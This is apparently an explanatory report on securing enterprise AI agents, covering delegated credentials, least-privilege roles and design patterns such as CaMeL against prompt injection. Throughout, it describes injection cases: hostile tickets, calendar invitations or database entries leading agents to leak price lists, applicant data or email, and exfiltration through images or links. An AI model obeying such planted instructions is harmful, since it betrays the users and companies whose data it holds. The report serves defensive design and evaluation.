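In products for businesses, an employee often sets the agent's triggers, actions and limits, and then an event such as a new email can start the agent with nobody involved in the task. Staufer and colleagues found this pattern in six agents. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four had none documented even though their agents could act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or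 withdraw the whole deployment.

Information on safety was scarcer. The index had eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. Developers documented sandboxing or similar isolation for nine agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system card (a developer's published safety report). A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because Qu and colleagues found that the same model can behave very differently in different products.

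A missing entry doesn't prove that an agent lacks a control, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the products and only four of the developers they contacted gave substantive comments. But a customer who can't find out whether an agent runs in a sandbox should not assume that it does.

### Are runs still short and controlled?

Newer studies measure minutes, actions and parallel agents instead of steps before a person intervenes, so none of them directly updates the 68% figure. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the engineering-analytics firm Jellyfish, provides a second set of Claude Code data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses Codex use up to June 2026, including use by OpenAI's employees. *AgentTime* (October 2026) times agents on a benchmark in which they rebuild existing programs.

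| Source | What it timed | Typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code turns, to January 2026 | 45 seconds (median) | Over 45 minutes (top 0.1%) |
| *AI Agent Autonomy* | Claude Code sessions | 1 minute (median) | 94 minutes (top 0.1%) |
| Johnston and colleagues | All Codex work for one OpenAI employee in a day, June 2026 | 2.5 hours (median) | About 71 hours (top 1%) |
| *AgentTime* | One test task, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 17.5 minutes (mean) | 38 minutes |
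| *AgentTime* | One test task, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 85 minutes (mean) | 177 minutes |

The typical run in everyday use was still very short, but the longest runs were getting longer. In Anthropic's data, the minimum duration of the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in about three months. OpenAI's heaviest users ran several agents at once, for a combined 71 hours in a day. But duration is a rough measure of independence. In the test runs, Claude Code took about five times as long as Codex and passed 65% of the tests, compared with 61% for Codex.

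Running agents in parallel remained unusual outside the AI companies. Johnston and colleagues found that 67% of Codex users in other organisations never ran two agents at once during a week in June, whereas 29% of users at OpenAI ran five or more at some point. OpenAI's employees have unlimited usage and know the product well, so their habits may indicate how other companies will use agents in future, but they don't represent current use elsewhere. Counts of subagents can also overstate the amount of parallel work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that Codex often created subagents without running several of them at the same time.

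Outside programming, the evidence from 2026 mostly agrees with Pan and colleagues. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits, and where several agents were involved, one usually handed the case to the next. One exception is Cisco, which gave all 90,000 employees a personal agent backed by more than 800 specialised subagents, according to *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many subagents work on one request or what each can access.

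People also still check much of the work. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions. But employees do not always know what controls apply. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports that 32 of 33 respondents from teams at one software organisation said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. Of ten people who answered another questionnaire, one said the agent could act without supervision, three said it needed approval, two said it could not act and four were unsure.

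Organisations therefore appear to prefer short, controlled runs for most business uses, although the evidence comes from small or selective samples. This preference is weakening among the heaviest users of coding agents. An agent left alone for an hour may complete hundreds of tool calls, so limits have to work while it is running. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey in which 21% of enterprises could not halt an agent's excessive spending in real time. The median enterprise used three platforms to coordinate its agents, and a spending cap on one would not necessarily apply to the others.

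## How does an agent get an identity and limited credentials?

A database can limit what an agent does only if the credential sent with each request distinguishes the agent from everyone else. A company can let the agent use an employee's credentials, put it on an account that several programs share, or give it its own identity with part of the employee's authority. The choice determines how much a thief could do with a stolen credential and whether anyone could later work out what happened.

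### Whose credentials the agent uses

Suppose Maria, an accounts clerk, asks an agent to match the week's invoices to purchase orders. Maria can read invoices and purchase orders, approve small payments and see her team's salaries. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent Maria's token. Red Hat, a software company, calls this impersonation because every system then treats the agent as Maria. Anyone who steals the token can also see the salaries, which the agent doesn't need to match invoices. If either Maria or the agent opens the salary file, the log shows Maria's name. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from Auth0, which sells login software, adds that the agent keeps all of Maria's permissions for every later task, whereas she would use them selectively.

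A service account belongs to software instead of a person. If the invoice agent, a reporting script and a payroll agent share one, the account needs enough access for all three, and anyone who steals its key gets all of that access. The log contains the account's name but not which program acted or who asked it to. Microsoft warned in guidance published in July 2026 that shared secrets also make revocation slow and incomplete. Here, the company can't disable the invoice agent's key without also stopping the payroll agent.

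Service accounts often use a static API key, which is essentially a password for software, and it works until someone replaces it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It calls static keys an antipattern (a common bad practice) for agents, partly because such a key doesn't identify who is using it.

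Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and receives a stated part of Maria's authority.

| | Maria's own token | Shared service account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief can do | Everything Maria's token allows | Everything that any program on the account needs | Only the delegated actions, until the token expires |
| What the log can show | Maria | The account | The agent, Maria and the task |
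| How to cut off the agent | End Maria's session, which also locks her out | Replace the key for every program | Disable the agent's identity |

Red Hat built a demonstration in which an agent acting for a user can open only documents that both the user and the agent are allowed to read. One user, Bob, has access to finance and administration documents and can open three of the five documents in the demonstration: a financial report, the administration policies and a public summary. He delegates to an agent that may read finance and engineering documents. Finance is the only department they share, so the agent can open the financial report and the public summary for him. Even an agent with access to every department can't open the personnel guidelines for Bob, because Bob can't open them himself.

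The intersection is only an upper limit. If Bob wants a summary of one report, the agent can still read every other finance document, so the token has to narrow the access further.

Some agents run without a user, for example to reconcile accounts every night. Red Hat's demonstration refuses any request without a user behind it, which is safe but rules out such work. The alternative is to give the agent limited authority of its own. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a design that makes this choice separately for each tool server. The agent makes one query with a token issued on the employee's behalf and uses its own identity for the data warehouse. It has no authority to send email, which other software sends after approval.

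### One request from start to finish

OpenAI describes a two-stage arrangement in which a task token represents the whole job and the agent's software exchanges it for narrower credentials. It could work as follows for Maria's invoices.

1. Maria signs in and starts the task. The company's authorisation server, the software that issues tokens, creates a task token that links Maria, the running agent and the purpose, which is to match this week's invoices.
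2. The agent decides to look up a purchase order. The harness presents the task token and the agent's own credential to the authorisation server, and asks for permission to read purchase orders.
3. The server checks that Maria may read purchase orders, that this agent may read them and that the task calls for it. It then issues a credential that works only in the purchasing system, only for reading and only for ten minutes. Engineers call this swap token exchange.
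4. The purchasing system checks the credential again, returns the purchase order and records the request.
5. The credential expires. If the agent now tries to make a payment, it needs another credential, which the server can refuse.

The credential from the third step might contain these fields.

| Field | Sample value | What it tells the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | invoice-agent-07 | Which agent is asking |
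| sub (subject) | maria | Whose authority the agent is using |
| aud (audience) | purchasing-system | Which system should accept the token |
| scope | purchase-orders:read | What the agent may do |
| exp (expiry) | 10:24 | When the token stops working |
| task | match-invoices-week-32 | Why the agent needs access |

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the client_id field and the user in the subject field, and they allow extra fields, such as the task field in this example. Red Hat's demonstration instead makes the agent the subject and puts the user in a field called "act", for actor. A system built for one layout but given the other could check the agent's permissions instead of Maria's, so everyone who handles the tokens has to agree on the layout. Red Hat's version also records chains of agents. If the invoice agent passes work to a reviewing agent, the new token contains the old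 one, and each agent in the chain can only reduce the permissions.

The model never receives a credential in this process, as Kasselman and colleagues require. But an injected instruction can still cause the agent to misuse a credential through the harness, so the credential's scope matters.

Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but not how much the thief can do in that time. A program can copy thousands of records in ten minutes. Most tokens of this kind are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Kasselman and colleagues describe a stronger alternative that ties the credential to a secret key. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief who copied only the credential couldn't use it.

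During a long task, an agent needs a new credential when its first one expires. OAuth, the most common system for delegating access, handles this with refresh tokens, longer-lived credentials that the agent's software exchanges for new short-lived ones. If a thief gets the refresh token, the ten-minute limit on the short-lived credentials offers little protection. Auth0 sells a vault that stores refresh tokens away from the agent and gives it only the short-lived credentials.

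Stopping an agent before its token expires is also difficult. A purchasing system can check some tokens itself using the issuer's digital signature, but it may then not learn that the issuer has cancelled a token early. For other tokens, it asks the authorisation server each time, which is slower but detects cancellations. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend systems that send revocation notices, and they require recipients to stop accepting the old token. OpenAI advises companies to confirm that access issued before a suspension has ended.

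The purchasing system may consist of several services that pass the request along. If they also pass on the original token, someone who found it in a log file could reuse it for a different request, perhaps with a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues suggest exchanging the original token for a transaction token, which works for one transaction with fixed details, including the amount.

### What OAuth, MCP and the IETF draft provide

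OAuth lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password, such as letting a scheduling app see their calendar. Usually, the agent sends the user to a login page to approve the access. The authorisation server then gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for a token after proving its own identity. An agent with no user skips the login page and proves only its own identity. The engineers who maintain OAuth are still adapting it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that they spent a series of meetings in September discussing whether its assumptions hold when software acts with less human involvement.

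The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent and its tools. Its current *Authorization* rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026) require the agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, and require the server to reject tokens issued for any other. *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it received. If the server needs data from another service, it has to obtain a separate token. Together these rules stop a token for the calendar from opening the expense system. *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization* (McAdams, 2025), a proposal that now has final status, covers agents that run without a user.

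These protections have gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the rules recommend short-lived tokens but don't require them. The rules cover servers that the agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on the same computer and exchanges text directly with the agent's software takes its credentials from its environment instead. How tightly an agent can be limited also depends on how finely the tool's developers divide its permissions. Auth0 gives the example of a billing system whose only relevant permission is to change anything in billing. An agent that needs this permission to make small refunds can also cancel subscriptions, however carefully the authorisation server handles its token.

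Servers built for earlier versions of MCP may not follow the current rules, a concern raised in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). Nobody has a good count of how many do not comply. Brennenstuhl, in *Agent authorization, on the record*, is checking 39 public servers against 23 requirements, but by early November had observations for only 611 of the 897 combinations.

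Large companies complained that every employee had to approve every server separately. An extension that the Model Context Protocol's maintainers declared stable in June 2026 moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system that employees log in to. An administrator enables a server once, and employees get access according to their groups and roles. The security team can set policy and see who has access in one place, and employees can no longer connect a personal account by mistake. But access depends on the employee's job, so it can be much broader than one task requires. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic has added it to Claude.

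The IETF draft covers more than MCP does, because it describes how to identify an agent, issue its credentials, delegate authority to it and record what it did. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, Okta and OpenAI. They deliberately proposed no new protocol, and at a June meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) they argued that AI is software and that most of the necessary standards already exist.

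Kasselman and colleagues' draft is not yet a standard. The last version under its original name came out on 6 July 2026. The IETF's group on identity for workloads, the general term for running software, has since adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group has therefore agreed to work on the draft, but its contents can still change. According to the IETF's minutes of the group's July meeting, most speakers on the draft supported it, but one objected that it conflated definitions and another asked whether to separate agents from workloads. Later in the meeting, someone else doubted that every agent is a workload. This doubt matters in practice because, under the draft, every agent should have a verifiable identity, and an agent that consists of a few settings inside another company's product may not have one.

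Subagents are another open problem. Another speaker at the meeting said that subagents often use the credentials of the lead agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the lead. This repeats the impersonation problem between agents. The speaker proposed recording each step of delegation, while another participant thought existing OAuth methods could prevent subagents from sharing the lead's credentials. In a related proposal, *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), Anthropic's Paul Carleton adapts the draft's framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer and gives every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns.

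### Small roles and temporary access

Whatever standard carries the permissions, someone has to choose them, and Microsoft describes how this commonly goes wrong. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because the first use only involves reading and the role is quick to assign. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, they grant broader access than they intended, and nobody reviews it later.

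Microsoft recommends roles that match the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as summarising documents with a certain label or creating a draft ticket. Each role should specify where it applies, which data it covers and which operations it allows. An agent that investigates faults in a customer database might have one role for reading error records and another for correcting an address. With separate roles, a mistaken or manipulated agent can't change anything while it is investigating.

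The agent should hold only the reading role most of the time. When it finds a wrong address, it requests the writing role for that correction, and the role lapses afterwards. Microsoft calls this just-in-time elevation. The expiry needs to be automatic, because temporary access otherwise becomes permanent in practice. The agent's identity stays the same throughout, so the log is continuous and one person remains responsible for the agent.

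MCP's procedure for gaining extra permissions only partly follows this advice. When a server refuses a request for lack of permission, it can name the permission required, and the agent's software asks for a new token. Under MCP's rules, that request should include every permission the software asked for before, plus the new one. An agent that started with permission to read files and needed to write once will therefore request a token that allows both. This spares the user from approving the same access repeatedly, but permissions accumulate during the task, whereas Microsoft wants them to drop back. A company could avoid this by using a separate token for the one write and discarding it afterwards.

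### How reasonable permissions combine

Roles that are each carefully limited can still be dangerous in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk when someone reviews it alone, but together they allow sequences of actions that nobody approved.

For example, a support agent might be allowed to read tickets, search the company's files for answers, and email customers. Three managers could approve these permissions separately and each be right. But anyone can open a ticket, so an outsider controls part of what the agent reads. A ticket with injected instructions might lead the agent to find a confidential price list and email it to the sender, using only permissions it legitimately holds.

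Limiting the agent to permissions its user also holds doesn't solve this, because an employee who uses the agent may well hold all three. Removing any one permission would break the sequence but make the agent less useful. Restricting the email permission to replies that contain no attachments and quote only published documents would preserve more of the agent's usefulness, but enforcing this takes more work than removing a permission.

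Reviewing combinations of permissions by hand quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 15 permissions has 105 possible pairs and 455 possible groups of three. Microsoft therefore recommends tools that analyse an agent's permissions together.

### Working out permissions from the task

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) proposes to automate both decisions, what a task needs and what it must not combine. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that companies usually give an agent every tool its role might need and leave them all available during every task. The proposed system would instead decide for each task, using three sources:

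- **A ceiling for each role.** A support agent could never receive payroll access, whatever the task.
- **A classifier that reads the task.** It predicts which permissions below the ceiling this particular request requires.
- **Forbidden combinations.** Company policy rules out certain permissions together, even if each is allowed alone.

In the support example, the ceiling might include tickets, files and email. For a request to find out why a customer's order is late, the classifier might select only tickets and email. If it also selected files, a rule against combining confidential files with outgoing email could block that selection. However, the rule would have to apply across tasks, because an agent could save a confidential passage in one task and email it in the next.

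To prepare a test of this design, Noyan generated 600 requests that employees of an imaginary company might make. The company has several departments and a written policy. Each request is labelled with the minimum permissions it needs, from a list of 15. A separate pass assigned the labels so that the permissions would not shape the wording of the requests.

A human review of 60 of the 600 records gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.967. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Noyan calculated the score after adjudication, when reviewers settle disputed cases, so it shows that the final labels are consistent but is little evidence of how often two people would independently choose the same permissions.

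The other result is that the number of requests that exceeded their role's ceiling fell from 46 to 3 after Noyan revised the policy and the dataset together. A violation can mean that the ceiling is too low for real work or that the request doesn't belong to that role, so finding violations helps whoever writes the policy. But revising the policy and the dataset until they agree would reduce the count even if the finished system protected nobody. Noyan acknowledges that the result doesn't prove the architecture works.

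Synthetic requests can't settle that question, because real employees write vague requests, combine several jobs in one message and change their minds halfway through. The dataset can't show how often a classifier would misread real requests, or how often an agent with the minimum permissions would get stuck. It also can't show how much harm the system would prevent, which depends on what attackers try and which mistakes agents make. A company could learn more by running the classifier on its own requests in the observe-only mode Noyan describes, which records permission requests that don't fit the task but blocks nothing.

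### Granting access before the path is known

The classifier and the task token both depend on knowing what the task will require. But Auth0 notes that two runs of the same prompt on the same data can produce different tool calls. Maria's agent may need only the purchasing system, or it may also need access to email because a supplier sent a corrected invoice there. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the user's objective into specific access requests, but their draft omits the method. The standards can safely carry a narrow permission once someone has chosen it, but choosing it is still the hard part.

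One approach is to plan the task first and grant only the permissions the plan lists. This works well for a fixed workflow, where the steps are known. An agent with more freedom will sometimes need a permission the plan left out, and a company tired of interrupted tasks will be tempted to add extra permissions just in case.

Auth0 suggests deciding whether to grant permission when the agent proposes an action, so nobody has to predict all its steps in advance. For example, an agent starts without permission to make refunds. When it proposes one, the software around the model checks the amount, the customer and whether the agent has an open ticket for that order. If the checks pass, the software obtains a short-lived token for that refund. In Auth0's example, the agent may refund up to $50, so a request for $75 goes to a person.

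This is the most convincing reply, but it replaces one prediction with many small judgements, each only as good as the facts it uses. A manipulated agent can request a refund token as easily as one working properly. The refund amount is a reliable fact, but an open ticket is less reliable because an attacker posing as a customer can open one. Checking each step separately can also miss the total. Auth0 warns that an agent with full billing access could refund a $10,000 order in one step. Its sample rule prevents this by comparing each refund with a $50 limit, but it doesn't add up earlier refunds. Two hundred refunds of $50 would still total $10,000, so the company also needs a limit per order or per day.

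Longer runs make these judgements more frequent. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, considers incremental authorisation increasingly important because agents may keep working long after the user's first request. People can't carefully review every request for additional permissions, and if software approves these requests, it still needs a limit on what it can grant.

Companies can set that ceiling by recording which permissions an agent uses over a few weeks and removing the rest. This cuts unneeded access, but it can also remove a permission the agent needs only at the end of the quarter. The record also doesn't show whether the agent should have used each permission. If an agent regularly and unnecessarily searched the salary files while matching invoices, a ceiling based on its history would let it continue.

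## Which designs stop hostile text from triggering harmful actions?

An outsider's ticket could get the support agent to leak a price list even if the agent stays within its permissions. Narrow credentials limit the damage but don't remove the outsider's influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to remove it through the agent's design. The principle is that once an agent has read untrusted content, meaning text an outsider could have written, that content must be unable to trigger a consequential action. A consequential action is one that can do harm, such as deleting a file or sending out private data.

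The principle doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They therefore propose six patterns, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

### Six patterns and one request

Suppose Maria, the accounts clerk, tells her AI assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss". Anyone can send Maria a calendar invitation, so a meeting description might contain instructions to forward her email to a stranger. An ordinary agent decides what to do next after reading the calendar, so a vulnerable model might follow those instructions.

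The action-selector pattern lets the model choose from a list of actions that developers prepared, but never shows it the results. One action might be to email today's schedule to the user's manager. When Maria asks for this, the model selects that action, and ordinary code copies the calendar and sends it to her manager John's address in the company directory. The model never sees the hostile invitation, so the invitation can't influence it. The invitation's text may still appear in the email, because the code copies whatever the calendar contains. Maria can also ask only for things the developers anticipated, so the assistant can't leave out her private appointments unless someone built that option.

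Under plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For Maria, it plans to read today's calendar and then email John. His address is already in the plan, so the invitation can't redirect the email or add a second one. But the model writes the email's text after reading the calendar, so the attacker can still corrupt that text. John might receive a schedule with a false meeting, or a message that seems to be from Maria and asks him to approve a payment.

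The recipient is safe only because Maria specified it in her request. If she had asked the assistant to notify her regular collaborators, it would have had to work out who they were from her mailbox, where an attacker could influence the answer. Committing to a list of tools protects even less if the plan doesn't fix what the tools will act on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has committed to finding and moving files. An injection could still make it move sensitive files to a public network drive. The pattern also rules out tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as checking for clashing meetings and asking an organiser to move one.

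The map-reduce pattern splits untrusted content into pieces, gives each piece to a separate model without tools, and restricts what that model can return. For each of Maria's meetings, a model might return a start time, an end time and a category from a fixed list, and ordinary code would assemble the email from these. A hostile invitation can make its own entry wrong, but it can't change the other entries or add its own text to John's email. The email has to leave out meeting titles, because free text could carry an instruction, so John no longer learns what the meetings are about. The pattern suits jobs that treat each item separately, such as finding this month's invoices in a folder, but not jobs that compare items, such as looking for contradictions between two contracts.

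The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives tools to a privileged model that never reads untrusted content and leaves that reading to a quarantined model without tools. The quarantined model formats Maria's calendar, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as SCHEDULE. The privileged model issues a command to email SCHEDULE to John without seeing the text, which the software inserts when it sends the message. The attacker can again corrupt the email's body but can't choose the action. However, the privileged model can't detect a nonsensical schedule or respond to something urgent in it.

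Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program before anything runs. For Maria's request, the program needs three lines, which read the calendar, have a quarantined model format it, and email the result to John. A longer program can contain conditions, so it could ask an organiser to move a meeting that clashes with another. An attacker could trigger that message by creating a clash, but couldn't trigger any action that wasn't already in the program. Hostile text can still corrupt the body of the email, and the agent can't adapt if the task needs a step that the privileged model left out of the program.

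Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's request. Maria might paste a paragraph from a website without noticing that it contains instructions. The model turns her request into a calendar query, and the software removes the request before a model formats the results. The pasted text then can't influence the wording of the email, though it may already have influenced the query. The assistant also loses any detail missing from the query, such as Maria's wish for a friendly tone. The pattern doesn't protect against the hostile invitation, which is one reason Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns.

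A corrupted message can do harm even when it goes to the right person. It can give the recipient false instructions, or carry a new prompt injection to an agent that reads their email. A reply to the attacker can also hide private information in characters that don't appear on the screen. Fixing the sequence of actions in advance doesn't prevent this, so a system also needs rules about which data may go where.

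### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the fullest version of code-then-execute and adds such rules. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. CaMeL would handle Maria's request as follows.

1. A privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python programming language.
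2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reads the calendar, it labels the data with where it came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model formats the schedule, and the interpreter labels the result according to everything that went into it.
4. Before the email goes out, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the recipient, the body and their labels. It then allows or refuses the call.

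Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how systems of this kind combine labels. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from several private sources is open only to people who may read all of them. Suppose Maria, John and their colleague Priya may read the details of a budget meeting, but only Maria may read those of a medical appointment. The readers of a schedule containing both are

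{Maria, John, Priya} ∩ {Maria} = {Maria}.

If the policy requires every recipient to be an authorised reader, it will block the email of the schedule to John, even though Maria asked for it. Kolluri and colleagues use a more permissive policy, which also allows data to leave if the agent decided to send it before untrusted content could influence the decision. That policy would let Maria's email through. It relies on her knowing what is in her calendar, whereas the stricter policy protects her if her request was careless. Neither policy checks whether the schedule is accurate, so any schedule sent to John could still include a false meeting.

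CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs. For example, a program might set a marker to "yes" and change it to "no" only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the marker stays at "yes" and keeps its public label, even though it now reveals that the balance is high.

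CaMeL's protection can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a lead agent, a database agent and a messaging agent each ran CaMeL. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and planted an instruction in the database. The lead agent included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. To prevent this, the researchers pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which an interpreter keeps apart.

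### What the protection costs

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. It pairs the tasks with goals that an attacker tries to achieve through injected text. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system completed 59.

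Other tests also found that CaMeL substantially reduced task success, though by different amounts. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from CaMeL and similar systems at up to 30% on AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

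Part of the variation comes from the set-ups. *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies, and the halving in the banking tasks suggests that such policies can greatly reduce performance. They also told the model what format each tool's output would take, because the model has to write its program before seeing the data the program will handle. Researchers presenting a rival system have less reason to tune CaMeL this carefully.

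Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the agent committed to a program before seeing any data. In some, a subagent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for other dates, which the lead agent's program then used. An ordinary agent can add a step when something unexpected happens. CaMeL is also slower than simple filters because it has to write longer programs, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

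Planning in advance takes more work when an agent works through a screen instead of calling tools with fixed formats. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model plan for every pop-up and login page it might meet. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Even with these longer plans, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading commercial models. Attackers also had more branches to exploit. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it, because the plan included a step for dismissing such notices.

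Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it would in practice. It acts freely in the tests, but many real products ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted only tasks completed without any approval, and assumed that an unprotected agent would need approval for every consequential action. By this measure, with OpenAI's o3-mini model, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, completed 50.1% because it needed approval only for actions that broke a policy.

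By this measure, the protection makes the agent more useful. This holds for a company that would otherwise have people approve every consequential action, but many users already let their agents run without approval, and for them the tasks the agent can no longer complete are a real drawback.

### Successors that lose less

Several systems from 2026 try to reduce the drawbacks of these defences at different points. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planning model information about the policies and labels so that it can avoid plans that would break a rule. With o3-mini, it raised the share of tasks completed without approval from 50.1% to 59.1%. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, it completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed about half as many approvals.

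PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted content. If a colleague emails Maria a list of ten jobs for her assistant, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks an injected instruction in the email, her endorsement gives it the same standing as her own request.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL, checks the possible paths through a program before running it. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the model for repair. In one of their examples, a security agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. Checking first saves the model usage costs of running a plan that was bound to fail. However, the check simplifies loops, so it sometimes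 rejects a safe program.

Garby and colleagues rebuilt the label tracking with a machine-checked proof that it has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL. With its checks on, their agent, RANDORI, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. They tested RANDORI only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, so it may do worse on other tasks.

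Benchmarks with predictable tasks can make any of these systems look better than it is. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced open-ended tasks in which an agent sometimes has to follow helpful instructions that it finds while working. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled with these tasks. The system described in *Kairos* (2026) did better, reducing the success rate of attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without an attack, it completed 51.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected agent. During attacks, it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent, so attackers may still be able to stop the work even when they can no longer steal anything.

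Other systems shift the burden to the people who approve actions. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell, which runs an agent's commands and tracks where data comes from. On average, it had requested 1.2 approvals by the time a person blocked the attack, compared with 4.1 for a loosely restricted sandbox. But when nobody was available to approve actions, its completion rate on knowledge tasks was 35.3 percentage points lower than the sandbox's.

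### Two rules for checking an agent

A company can't always build or buy a system like CaMeL, but it can check whether an agent has a dangerous combination of abilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of attack.

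An email assistant usually has the whole trifecta, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it and the assistant can send messages. Removing its ability to send email may not be enough. According to Willison, stolen data can also reach an outside server through an image the assistant loads from the web or a link it shows the user to click.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It allows an agent no more than two of the following properties in one session:

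- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because C includes changes as well as communication. An assistant that can read and delete Maria's email but cannot send data out lacks one part of the trifecta, yet it has all three of Meta's properties. Meta's rule is more useful here because a hostile email could cause the assistant to delete an important message.

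Meta also tests its rule on an email assistant. The table adds what each version would be useful for and what an attacker could still attempt.

| Properties kept | Restriction | Useful work left | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads email only from trusted senders | Handling routine requests from colleagues | Hostile text that a trusted sender forwards |
| A and C | Works in a test environment without private data | Trying out the assistant | Little of value to steal or damage |
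| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Summarising the inbox and drafting replies | Misleading text to a trusted recipient, or a bad draft that the checker misses |

The version that keeps A and B is the most useful, but like the patterns, it can still send an unreliable message to a safe recipient. To keep both properties, it must also restrict deletions and other changes.

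An agent can switch between these combinations during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's sequence. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in the agent's context, but the agent can no longer send any data out.

Meta says its rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and does not cover an agent's own mistakes. For example, the rule allows a coding agent that reads only trusted material to access and change live systems, so the agent can still delete the wrong database.

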